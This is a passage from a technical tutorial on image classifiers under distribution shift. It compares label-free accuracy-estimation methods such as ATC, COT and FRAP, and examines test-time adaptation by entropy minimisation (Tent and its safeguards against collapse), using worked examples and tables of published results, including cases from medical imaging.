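2. Make a pile of labels, one per input, with the class frequencies of the source.
3. Give each input one label from the pile. The cost is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to that label.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost and use the average cost as the estimated error.

Average confidence is equivalent to assigning every input its predicted class, which is the label with the lowest transport cost. COT's estimated error is therefore never lower than that of average confidence. A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the individual costs, because a few very high costs can distort the average.

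In the chest X-ray example, the assumption is false and COT overestimates the error. The classifier gives 760 of 1,000 target patients an 81.8% probability of being sick and the other 240 an 88.9% probability of being healthy. Because half of the source patients were sick, COT assigns 500 sick and 500 healthy labels to the target patients. It therefore has to label 260 of the 760 as healthy, each of which adds 0.818 to the expected number of errors, and its estimated error is 33%. The true error was 16.5% under covariate shift and 12% under label shift, with the disease more common than in the source in both cases. Average confidence gives an estimate of 16.5%, which is correct under covariate shift.

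The results reverse when the centres of the two bell curves move from −1 and 1 to 2 and 4. The classes remain equally common after this shift, and the true error is 48.9%.

| Method | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 3% |
| Difference of confidences | 3% |
| ATC | 2% |
| Disagreement between two classifiers | close to 0% |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 47% |
| Disagreement-discrepancy bound | at most 65% |

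The first three methods fail because entropy falls as the error rises. Two classifiers trained on plenty of source data would have almost the same boundary, so they would share nearly all their errors. COT succeeds because the classifier labels 99% of target inputs positive, which cannot be right if half of them are negative. The bound comes from a critic that labels everything negative, and so disagrees with the classifier on half of the source inputs and 99% of the target inputs.

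### Results from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The next table gives some of their results after temperature scaling on source data. Each figure is a mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy.

| Target | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
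| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, known subgroups | 10.46 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's narrow classes into broader ones. In the rows for new subgroups, the target contains narrow classes that were missing from the training data, such as a new breed of a known kind of animal. ATC was still the best method there, but its estimates were off by 18 points, which makes them of little use for deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

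ATC also depended less on calibration than average confidence did. Without temperature scaling, accuracy estimates from average confidence were off by 18.13 points on the natural ImageNet shifts, while those from the entropy version of ATC were off by 2.06 points.

One possible improvement is to learn the relation between a score and accuracy from labelled shifted data. Garg and colleagues tried this with the difference of confidences on Living-17, fitting a line to targets with known subgroups. On new subgroups, the line reduced the error from 24.41 points to 13.26. ATC had an error of 10.22 in the same comparison without a fitted line, so the relation fitted on known subgroups carried over only partly.

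Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, also fitted a curve, but to a score that measures how the classifier changes during entropy minimisation, a procedure that updates it to make its predictions more certain. Their method, Weighted Flips, has four steps:

1. Record the classifier's predictions and confidence for 1,000 target images.
2. Adapt the classifier to the target by entropy minimisation for 1,000 steps.
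3. Find the images whose predicted class has changed, and add up their original confidence percentiles. A flip counts for more if the classifier was initially confident.
4. Convert this sum into an accuracy with a curve fitted on labelled ImageNet photographs, both clean and distorted.

The reasoning is that a classifier with high accuracy on a dataset already groups its images into clear clusters, so the adaptation changes few predictions. The fitted curve was

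accuracy = 0.00036w² − 0.32w + 75.66

where w is the weighted sum of flips. With no flips, the estimated accuracy is about 76%. If 200 images flip and their average percentile is 0.5, then w = 100 and the estimate is 47%.

Press and colleagues tested Weighted Flips with a ResNet-50 on 23 datasets. Its mean absolute error was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for COT, 11.81 for ATC, 22.29 for the difference of confidences and 26.02 for average confidence. One dataset of deliberately obfuscated images strongly affected these averages. ATC and average confidence were both off by 99.90 points on it, while COT was off by 0.12. One would expect these errors if the classifier put nearly every image into a single class with complete confidence. Without each method's worst dataset, the averages fall to 5.03 for Weighted Flips, 7.16 for COT and 7.81 for ATC.

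The method assumes that a given number of flips corresponds to the same accuracy on the target as on the distorted images used to fit the curve. This assumption held least well on ImageNet-A, where the accuracy estimate was off by 21.61 points, and on a set of images from classes outside ImageNet, where it was off by 18.07. ATC was much better on some natural shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, where it was off by 0.45 points and Weighted Flips by 4.70. The curve did transfer between networks. Five of the eight models tested with it had a smaller estimation error than the ResNet-50 it was fitted for.

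### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the logits. ATC applies a single threshold to all classes, although a classifier may need much more confidence to be reliable on one class than on another. ALSA places a set of reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled source inputs. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is right. ALSA learns the position, strength and reach of each anchor from the source labels. An input far from every anchor is assigned the chance of a random guess. ALSA then averages the chances over the target inputs to estimate accuracy.

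ALSA measures distance by the angle between two logit vectors. If a new scanner doubled all the logits for an image, the classifier's confidence would rise but the ALSA estimate would stay the same. The method assumes that predictions with similar logits are equally likely to be right in both domains, which is false when the classifier relies on a shortcut that no longer works in the new domain.

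The next table gives some of the mean absolute errors. Office-31 contains pictures of office objects from three domains, and ogbn-arxiv is a network of scientific papers whose topics the classifier predicts over time.

| Target | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 6.57 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 9.46 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
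| Office-31 | 38.67 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| ogbn-arxiv, average of four models | 9.06 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

ALSA's error stayed below ten points on every dataset, while every other method exceeded ten on at least one. But ATC was more accurate than ALSA on ImageNet-V2 and both sets of distorted images. An operator who expects a mild shift may do better with ATC, while one who doesn't know how large the shift is has more reason to choose ALSA.

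All of these methods get their evidence from the classifier itself or from models trained on the same source data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second opinion from CLIP or SigLIP, models that learned to match images with text from a very wide range of sources. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. Run both the classifier and the outside model on the target images.
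2. Choose a temperature for the outside model that makes its probabilities resemble the classifier's as closely as possible.
3. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the corresponding average, and add up the products. The sum is high when the classifier is confident and the outside model agrees with it.
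5. Set a threshold for this score on labelled source images, as in ATC, and estimate the target error as the share of images below it.

Suppose the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the outside model outputs (0.1, 0.9) after step 2. They are equally confident, so the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the outside model had agreed, the score would have been 0.82. The lower score under disagreement can reveal a confident error that entropy alone would miss.

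Li and colleagues compared FRAP with older methods on 18 groups of test sets. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Method | Average of 18 | MNIST | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 200 ImageNet classes, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 1.97 | 11.54 | 7.99 |
| Disagreement | 14.87 | 25.05 | 7.04 | 30.22 |
| ATC, entropy | 8.48 | 13.80 | 12.67 | 6.86 |
| COT | 7.65 | 6.04 | 11.17 | 3.02 |
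| COTT | 6.72 | 13.81 | 11.96 | 4.38 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 | 10.56 | 7.54 | 6.14 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 12.42 | 2.14 | 9.98 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error by a small margin and was the best method on six of the 18 groups. Its advantage was largest on everyday photographs, which CLIP handles well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP's effectiveness depends on how well the outside model handles the target data. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, FRAP with CLIP was off by more than 12 points, compared with 2 for average confidence.

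With random probabilities in place of the outside model's, the average error was 8.10, still slightly lower than ATC's. Using CLIP's probabilities instead lowered the average error by only about 1.6 points. A general model will probably be of little help to a laboratory whose kind of images was rare in the model's training data.

The error also depends on the benchmark. The entropy version of ATC was off by 2.85 points on natural CIFAR-10 shifts in 2022 and by 12.67 in Li and colleagues' comparison, perhaps partly because the latter included networks saved at different stages of training. A published average is therefore a poor guide to the error for a particular classifier and target.

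### Ranking models on one target

A laboratory that has several classifiers may only need to know which will do best on the new images. A score can rank them without estimating their accuracy, as long as better classifiers get higher scores. Ranking has a different difficulty, which is that the classifiers may differ in calibration, so one with lower entropy than another may be more accurate or just more overconfident.

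Deng and colleagues compared two kinds of score, and combinations of them. Some, such as mean entropy, measure how certain the individual predictions are. Others measure how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. One of these averages the class probabilities over all target inputs, then takes the entropy of that average. This entropy is low if the classifier has collapsed, meaning that it puts most inputs into a few classes.

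The nuclear norm combines certainty and spread. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of predictions with one row per input and one column per class. The singular values measure how much the rows vary in independent directions. Dividing the sum by a constant that depends on the table's size makes its maximum 1. The examples below have two classes and 1,000 inputs.

| Predictions | Mean entropy | Entropy of the average | Nuclear norm |
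|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of (1, 0) and 500 of (0, 1) | 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 900 of (1, 0) and 100 of (0, 1) | 0 | 0.325 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 of (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 of (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Mean entropy does not distinguish the first three rows, although the third classifier predicts only one class. The entropy of the average prediction is the same in the first and last rows, although the last classifier is guessing. The nuclear norm separates all four rows, and it falls less than the entropy of the average prediction when one class becomes more common.

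Deng and colleagues used these scores to rank three groups of models: hundreds of ImageNet models, 65 CIFAR-10 models, and further models for tissue slides, wildlife photographs and pictures in different styles. They measured the rank correlation between each score and the models' true performance, where 1 means the same order, then averaged it within each group and across the groups. The averages were 0.883 for the nuclear norm, 0.848 for COT, 0.760 for ATC, 0.580 for mean entropy (with low entropy counting as good) and 0.529 for the entropy of the averaged prediction.

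ATC had an average correlation of 0.942 on the ImageNet targets but only 0.111 on tissue slides from a new hospital, where the nuclear norm reached 0.772. On the wildlife photographs, where some animals are far more common than others, the entropy of the averaged prediction had a correlation of −0.415, so models with more evenly spread predictions tended to be worse.

### Choosing an encoder for blood cells

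Sharma and Tapadiva found in August 2026 that a change in class frequencies can make a selection score favour a poor model. They compared 15 image encoders, each with a simple classifier trained on top to recognise five types of white blood cell. On source images, all 15 had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the five types) between 0.98 and 0.997. On images from other laboratories, their scores fell by 34% to 72% and their order changed. The best encoder on the source ranked tenth on the target with the largest shift.

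They then tried to pick the best encoder using unlabelled target images. They measured the selection regret, which is the best encoder's macro-F1 minus the chosen one's. Choosing by mean entropy gave an average regret of 0.287 even when the five cell types were equally common. Choosing by the entropy of the averaged prediction seemed to work almost perfectly until they changed the mix of cell types. The table gives the regret on the target with the largest shift.

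| Mix of cells in the target | Chosen by entropy of the averaged prediction | Chosen by source performance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to ordinary blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

With unequal shares, the method did worse than ignoring the target images and choosing the encoder that performed best on the source. Regret stayed high for batches of 8 to 400 images, so small samples were not the cause.

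When all cell types are equally common, an accurate classifier spreads its predictions evenly, and the entropy of the average prediction is close to its maximum of 1.61 nats. A common error on the new images was to misclassify rarer cells as neutrophils, which happened to 57% of lymphocytes with one encoder. Such errors concentrate the predictions on one type and lower the entropy of the average prediction, so a high value is a sign of a good encoder.

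Neutrophils are the most common white blood cell in ordinary blood, so an accurate classifier's predictions should be spread unevenly across the cell types. The table below compares an accurate classifier with one that mislabels a third of the neutrophils, spreading them evenly over the four other types. The shares are invented, and both classifiers are completely confident in every prediction.

| | Accurate classifier | Worse classifier |
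|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | 60% | 40% |
| Lymphocytes | 30% | 35% |
| Monocytes | 6% | 11% |
| Eosinophils | 3% | 8% |
| Basophils | 1% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The worse classifier has higher entropy because its errors make the predicted shares more equal. A classifier that guessed at random would have even higher entropy.

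The nuclear norm also ranks the worse classifier higher here, despite its good results in the larger comparison. This is consistent with a separate experiment in which Deng and colleagues made some ImageNet classes rarer than others and tested how well each score tracked one model's accuracy. Scores that combine certainty and spread became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. In the blood example, it is less than 2% as common. Average confidence and the difference of confidences still tracked accuracy well in the ImageNet experiment, but they do not detect a confident collapse.

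If a laboratory knows roughly how common each cell type should be, it can compare the predicted shares with the expected ones instead of rewarding an even spread. Deng and colleagues suggest this adaptation. It would favour the accurate classifier in the example, but it could penalise a good classifier if the patients had an illness that changed their blood counts.

Sharma and Tapadiva also tried choosing the encoder whose predictions agreed most with those of the other encoders. This method had a regret of 0.051 with equal shares, but they did not test it with unequal ones. They could not show that any label-free method was reliable for realistic mixes of cells, and they recommend choosing an encoder with labelled images from several representative domains.

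## Adapting a classifier by minimising entropy

Test-time adaptation updates one classifier on the unlabelled target images, most often by minimising the entropy of its predictions, whereas choosing among several finished classifiers leaves them unchanged.

### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The name is short for "test entropy". Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a feature x, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation s, then multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

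output = γ (x − μ) / s + β

The values of μ and s normally come from the source images, and γ and β come from training, like the network's other parameters. On the target, Tent has five steps:

1. Freeze every parameter except the scales and shifts.
2. Run a batch of target images, for example 200, through the network. In each normalisation layer, use the mean and standard deviation of this batch instead of the source values.
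3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Compute how the mean entropy changes with each scale and shift, and move them all one small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Keep the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

*Tent* requires a trained model that outputs probabilities and allows the calculation in step 4, so a vendor's classifier that returns only probabilities does not qualify. In 2020, the method lowered the error on distorted CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, and *Tent* reported the best result up to then on ImageNet-C, the distorted version of ImageNet.

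Step 2 can remove a shift without entropy minimisation. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the class centres move from −1 and 1 to 2 and 4 while the boundary stays at 0. Subtracting the batch mean of 3 returns the centres to −1 and 1, and the error drops from 48.9% to 15.9%. This works because the two classes are equally common. If 90% of the target inputs were positive, the batch mean would be 3.8 and the centres would end up at −1.8 and 0.2. The error would be 38%, compared with 9.8% without the adjustment.

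Some networks use group or layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each image. For these networks, Tent skips the new batch statistics and changes only the scales and shifts.

### The direction of the update

With two classes, let z be the positive class's logit minus the negative class's, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the probability of the positive class. The entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to z follows from the chain rule:

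1. dH/dp = ln((1 − p)/p) = −z
2. dp/dz = p(1 − p)
3. dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A descent step of size η subtracts η times the gradient, so it adds η z p(1 − p) to z. This quantity has the same sign as z, so the step moves any nonzero z further from zero, whatever the true label is.

| Probability p | z | Push per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.097 |
| 0.82 | 1.54 | 0.224 |
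| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 |

The push is strongest for moderately confident predictions, at a probability of about 0.82. It is zero for a prediction exactly on the boundary and fades as predictions approach certainty.

With more classes, a step raises the logit of every class whose probability is above exp(−H). For probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), H is 1.03 and exp(−H) is 0.36, so only the leading class's logit rises. For (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), exp(−H) is 0.39, so the logits of both leading classes rise.

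Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, state the underlying problem as a symmetry lemma that the entropy at z equals the entropy at −z. This holds because changing the sign of z swaps p and 1 − p, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Two models that are equally confident about every image but give some of them opposite labels therefore have the same mean entropy. With more classes, entropy stays the same when the probabilities are reordered, so (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both have entropy 0.11 nats.

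With two classes, exactly one of the two models is right about each image they disagree on, so their error rates are equal only if each is right about half of these images. Otherwise one model is better, but entropy cannot identify which. Shamsi and colleagues give the wrong exception when they add that the error rates must differ unless all the disputed images have the same true label.

### How a wrong prediction can become right

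Entropy minimisation can correct mistakes, even though the gradient for each misclassified image pushes it further towards its wrong class. Tent adjusts scales and shifts that all images share, so the batch as a whole determines how each image's prediction changes.

Suppose a single shift parameter adds the same amount to every image's z. The table shows two invented batches, each with five positive and five negative images. In both, the change of domain has raised z.

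| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| z of the positive images | 6 (all five) | 6 (all five) |
| z of the negative images | −2 (four), 0.5 (one) | −1 (two), 1.5 (three) |
| Average push on the shift parameter | −0.065 | +0.035 |
| Images labelled positive, before and after | 6, then 5 | 8, then 10 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 90%, then 100% | 70%, then 50% |
| Mean entropy, before and after | 0.22, then 0.13 | 0.27, then 0.02 |

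In Batch A, the misclassified image pushes the shift parameter up by 0.117, but the four negative images at −2 each push it down by 0.210. The positive images have little effect because the classifier is already almost certain about them. The parameter falls by about 2.3 before the pushes balance, which moves the misclassified image across the boundary to the correct side.

In Batch B, three of the five negative images have already crossed the boundary, and they outweigh the two that have not. The shift parameter therefore rises until the last two cross as well and the classifier labels every image positive. The parameter then keeps rising, because entropy keeps falling as z grows. The final figures are for a rise of 5.

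### Press and colleagues' experiments

The original argument for entropy minimisation was that confident predictions are more often right, so making a classifier more confident should mostly reinforce correct answers. The related justification in *WISE-ATTA* (2026) is that many shifts mainly lower confidence without changing the predicted class.

In 2024, Press and colleagues tested whether the correct predictions were responsible for the improvement. They ran Tent for 1,000 steps on ImageNet photographs with a medium level of random noise and measured accuracy on held-out noisy photographs. They then repeated the experiment without the images that the classifier had initially got right.

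| Images used for adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.38 |
| Only those classified wrongly at first | 10.50 |
| Only those whose correct class was not in the classifier's top ten | 7.88 |

The images missing from the second row made up 45% of the data and were more certain, with a mean entropy of 1.85 nats compared with 2.84 for the whole set. Removing them reduced the gain by only about 15%, so reinforcing predictions that were right from the start cannot be the main reason why entropy minimisation works. Some predictions may have become correct during adaptation and helped from then on. Low-entropy predictions can still be more accurate than high-entropy ones, which selective prediction relies on, but that correlation doesn't explain the benefit of adaptation.

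Press and colleagues looked for an explanation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each image before its final layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on many sets of distorted images. They measured how tightly the embeddings of these images clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from the class centres of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Accuracy first rose and later fell. In both phases, the clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed close to the ordinary class centres, and datasets whose clusters tightened more gained more accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the later phase, the clusters drifted away from those centres, and accuracy fell more where they drifted further (correlation −0.79).

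This account fits the two batches above. Entropy minimisation pulls together images that the network already treats alike, so a misclassified image improves if most of its neighbours are on the correct side of the decision boundary. Given the correlations, an operator cannot take tighter clusters as a sign of success. However, the correlations do not prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, since both could result from too many updates.

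### When adaptation helps and when it harms

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, separated the effect of new normalisation statistics from that of entropy minimisation. They applied 15 types of distortion to CIFAR-10 photographs at five severities, giving 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. For each condition, they restarted from the same trained network and adapted it in batches of 200, with one update per batch. The table gives the average accuracy at three of the severities.

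| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Over all 75 conditions, Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 points and new statistics alone raised it by 12.17, so more than nine tenths of the gain required no entropy minimisation. The additional gain from entropy minimisation was largest where the original classifier did worst. Under the heaviest impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, accuracy was 27.1% without adaptation, 63.7% with new statistics and 67.0% with Tent.

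Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and new statistics alone did so in seven. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the original classifier was already at least 90% accurate. Where adaptation lowered accuracy, the drop was slightly larger with Tent. At the mildest brightness change, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, compared with 0.79 for new statistics alone. The losses are small compared with the gains, but they are a reason to test for a shift first, as described earlier, and to leave the classifier unchanged if there is little sign of one.

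Batch size had a modest effect. On six of the distortions, Tent's accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this may be because larger batches give more reliable statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images.

They also ran Tent through 256 consecutive batches of changing, severe distortions without resetting it, and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy on random noise was two points higher the second time than the first. But 256 updates is a short run compared with the 50,000 in Press and colleagues' experiments, and CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, which suits batch statistics.

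### How collapse begins

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that the cause of a collapse like Batch B's is present before the first update. The change of domain moves the embeddings of some classes across the decision boundary, where they merge with another class. Tent then tightens the merged group as if it were a single cluster.

The main example uses images of breast tissue from five hospitals that use different stains and scanners. The classifier labels each image as normal tissue or tumour. The table gives the share of images in one class for three targets. The classifier was trained on images from hospital 2 for the first two rows and on ImageNet for the third.

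| Target | Class | True share | Predicted before Tent | Predicted after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, the initial bias was moderate and Tent corrected most of it, as in Batch A. At hospital 5, the classifier already labelled most tumours normal before adaptation, and Tent made it label the rest normal too, as in Batch B. Labelling everything normal reduces its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) from about 64% to 50%, which is chance. For the foggy photographs, Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog looks like the steam around a geyser.

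The mean can hide these failures. Over all 20 pairs of hospitals, Tent raised this type of network's mean balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, although it left accuracy at chance on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

When classes overlap, entropy minimisation can lead to collapse even without a domain shift. In the bell-curve example, mean entropy fell as both classes moved in the same direction. Changing the classifier's shift parameter affects its outputs in the same way, so entropy minimisation could turn the best possible classifier for the source into one that labels nearly everything positive. The shift parameter would stay where it was only if the batch were perfectly balanced.

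An older explanation was that a few images with unusually large gradients cause collapse, because gradients grow sharply just before a model collapses. Nielen and colleagues tested this by measuring each image's gradient before adaptation, then adapting on groups of images with small, medium or large gradients. The results were nearly the same across groups. Where Tent collapsed, leaving out the images with the largest gradients did not prevent it, so the large gradients are probably an effect of the collapse.

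### Safeguards

Later methods try to keep the benefits of entropy minimisation while preventing collapse.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates the classifier using only images whose entropy is below a fixed threshold. A common threshold is 0.4 times the maximum entropy, or 0.92 nats for ten classes. EATA also skips images that resemble those already used and penalises changes to parameters that were important on the source data. Nielen and colleagues think entropy filtering works because misplaced images are concentrated near the decision boundary, where entropy is high.

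The filter can also remove the images that would have corrected the model. In Batch A, the four correctly classified negative images at −2 have an entropy of 0.37 nats, above the two-class threshold of 0.28 nats, so the filter discards them along with the misclassified image. Only the positive images remain, and they slowly push the shift parameter in the wrong direction.

SAR combines an entropy filter with a search for flat minima. It lowers the highest entropy within a small distance of the current parameter values, rather than only the entropy at those values. In a flat region, one misleading batch should do less damage.

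DeYO uses a second criterion besides entropy. It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and checks how far the probability of the predicted class drops. A large drop suggests that the classifier was relying on the object's shape, so DeYO keeps the image. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that DeYO adapted on only about 14% of ImageNet-C images, and that the classifier's predictions were correct for only 60–70% of the images DeYO selected across four datasets. They note that shuffling may fail to filter out unreliable images when the classifier depends on texture or fine detail.

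RDumb resets to the original model every 1,000 steps, which limits how far the parameters can drift, but the reset may come too late. In Nielen and colleagues' run on foggy photographs, Tent's predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches.

Shamsi and colleagues compared several of these methods on a difficult version of ImageNet-C, in which images of the same class arrive together. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity.

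| Method | Average of 15 distortions | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 33.6% |
| Tent | 21.2% | 1.0% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| DeYO | 41.7% | 1.0% |

DeYO had the best average of the four but collapsed on fog, while SAR gained less and stayed stable. An operator who expects fog would therefore have reason to choose SAR despite its lower average. The figures also depend on the implementation, since Nielen and colleagues measured 30.3% for Tent in the same kind of test.

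A safeguard may prevent harm simply by preventing adaptation. SAR left the ResNet's balanced accuracy unchanged on three of the four medical datasets that Nielen and colleagues used. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, EATA's accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average.

They attribute this to the filtering. Judging by their settings, the filter responsible was probably the one that discarded any image whose class probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10 = 0.32, so the filter would reject practically every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be 0.03 and the image would pass. Anyone who reuses settings on a different problem should therefore count how many images each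 update uses.

DeYO did change the medical classifiers, but it did not always improve them. With a ResNet, it raised balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 92.7% on the breast tissue images, but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on tumour images from a different organ than the training data.

Nielen and colleagues propose a method called DSBR to correct the initial bias. It divides each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of images with the same predicted class. In Batch B, the classifier labels eight images positive and two negative, so the weights are 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 and 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5. The average push changes from +0.035 to −0.052, so the shift parameter now falls, and all ten images end up classified correctly.

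On the breast tissue images, DSBR raised the ResNet's mean balanced accuracy to 96.5% and did not collapse on any pair of hospitals. It depends on a good estimate of the predicted class shares, which is hard to get when images arrive grouped by class. On ImageNet-C, a Vision Transformer with the default setting had an accuracy of 64.4% when the classes were mixed and 42.2% when the images were grouped. Using a slower-moving average of the shares raised accuracy on the grouped images to 56.2%.

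Shamsi and colleagues adapt three sets of normalisation parameters at once, with a penalty that keeps the sets from becoming alike, and average the resulting predictions. With one image at a time, the ResNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.9%, compared with 44.4% for DeYO, but prediction took roughly three times as much computation.

### Signs of failure without labels

Before adapting, the operator can save a copy of the original classifier and set aside a fixed sample of target images that the updates never use. Nielen and colleagues evaluated their medical models on such a sample, 20% of each target, because an average over the whole stream can hide a late collapse. A model that was right on 90% of the first 18,000 images and 50% of the last 2,000 would still have a running accuracy of 86%. Averaging can also hide a collapse in measures that need no labels, so the operator should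 recompute them on the fixed sample after every few updates.

The predicted class shares are the most direct sign of collapse, and they can reveal a problem before adaptation starts. At hospital 5, the original classifier already labelled 85% of the images normal. If the operator expects about half of the images to show tumours, that is a reason not to run Tent. But the skew may reflect a real change in how common the classes are. A moderate skew is also hard to interpret, since the classifier labelled 63% of the images from hospital 4 normal, and Tent helped there. Comparing the shares with those of the saved copy shows whether adaptation is reducing or increasing the skew.

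Mean entropy is a poor guide to whether adaptation has worked, because the procedure is designed to lower it. In the invented batches, it ended lower in the one that collapsed. A sudden drop to almost zero is suspicious, but an ordinary value doesn't show that adaptation worked. Shamsi and colleagues used DeYO to adapt a Vision Transformer to blurred ImageNet photographs five times, changing only the random seed.

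| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

All five runs improved on the original accuracy of 27.1%, but the best and worst were 12 points apart. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given the second-worst accuracy.

The operator can also count label flips, which are images that the adapted model and the saved copy classify differently. A sharp rise in flips shows that the updates are changing many decisions, but those changes may or may not be improvements. The single flip in Batch A corrected a mistake, while the two flips in Batch B created new ones. Weighted Flips, described in the previous section, uses such changes to estimate the original model's accuracy.

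An operator who still has the source images can measure how far the target clusters have moved from the source class centres. In Press and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as this distance grew. Measuring it may miss the failure at hospital 5, where tumours moved close to the centre for normal tissue. Their distance from the nearest source centre could be small even though that centre belongs to the wrong class.

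If labelled source images are available, the adapted model can also be tested on them. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, name the loss of source knowledge and the accumulation of errors as the two main dangers of long adaptation. A large drop in source accuracy is a warning, but a small drop may result from fitting the new scanner. Unchanged source accuracy is only weak evidence about accuracy on the target images.

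AETTA estimates the adapted model's accuracy from how often its predictions disagree under Monte Carlo dropout, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). Disagreement alone would miss a complete collapse, because if a model assigns every image to the same class, its predictions never disagree. The operator should also check the share of predictions in each class.

Entropy minimisation makes wrong predictions more confident along with right ones, so entropy thresholds chosen before adaptation no longer apply afterwards. A laboratory that adapts its classifier but keeps its old threshold for referring images to a specialist would probably refer too few. Entropy minimisation can also damage the ranking of the inputs. On the breast tissue images, Tent slightly raised the ResNet's balanced accuracy, but its AUROC for distinguishing tumours from normal tissue fell from 0.970 to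 0.939. Across the medical datasets, none of the methods that Nielen and colleagues tested raised the average AUROC by more than 0.01.

All of these checks would miss some failures. Suppose a new stain makes 100 lymphocytes look like monocytes and 100 monocytes look like lymphocytes. The predicted class shares stay the same, and the wrongly labelled cells form tight clusters near the source centres. The saved copy makes the same 200 mistakes, so no predictions flip, and accuracy on the source images does not change. Entropy minimisation would only make the classifier more certain of these wrong labels.

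## Checking the estimates with a small labelled sample

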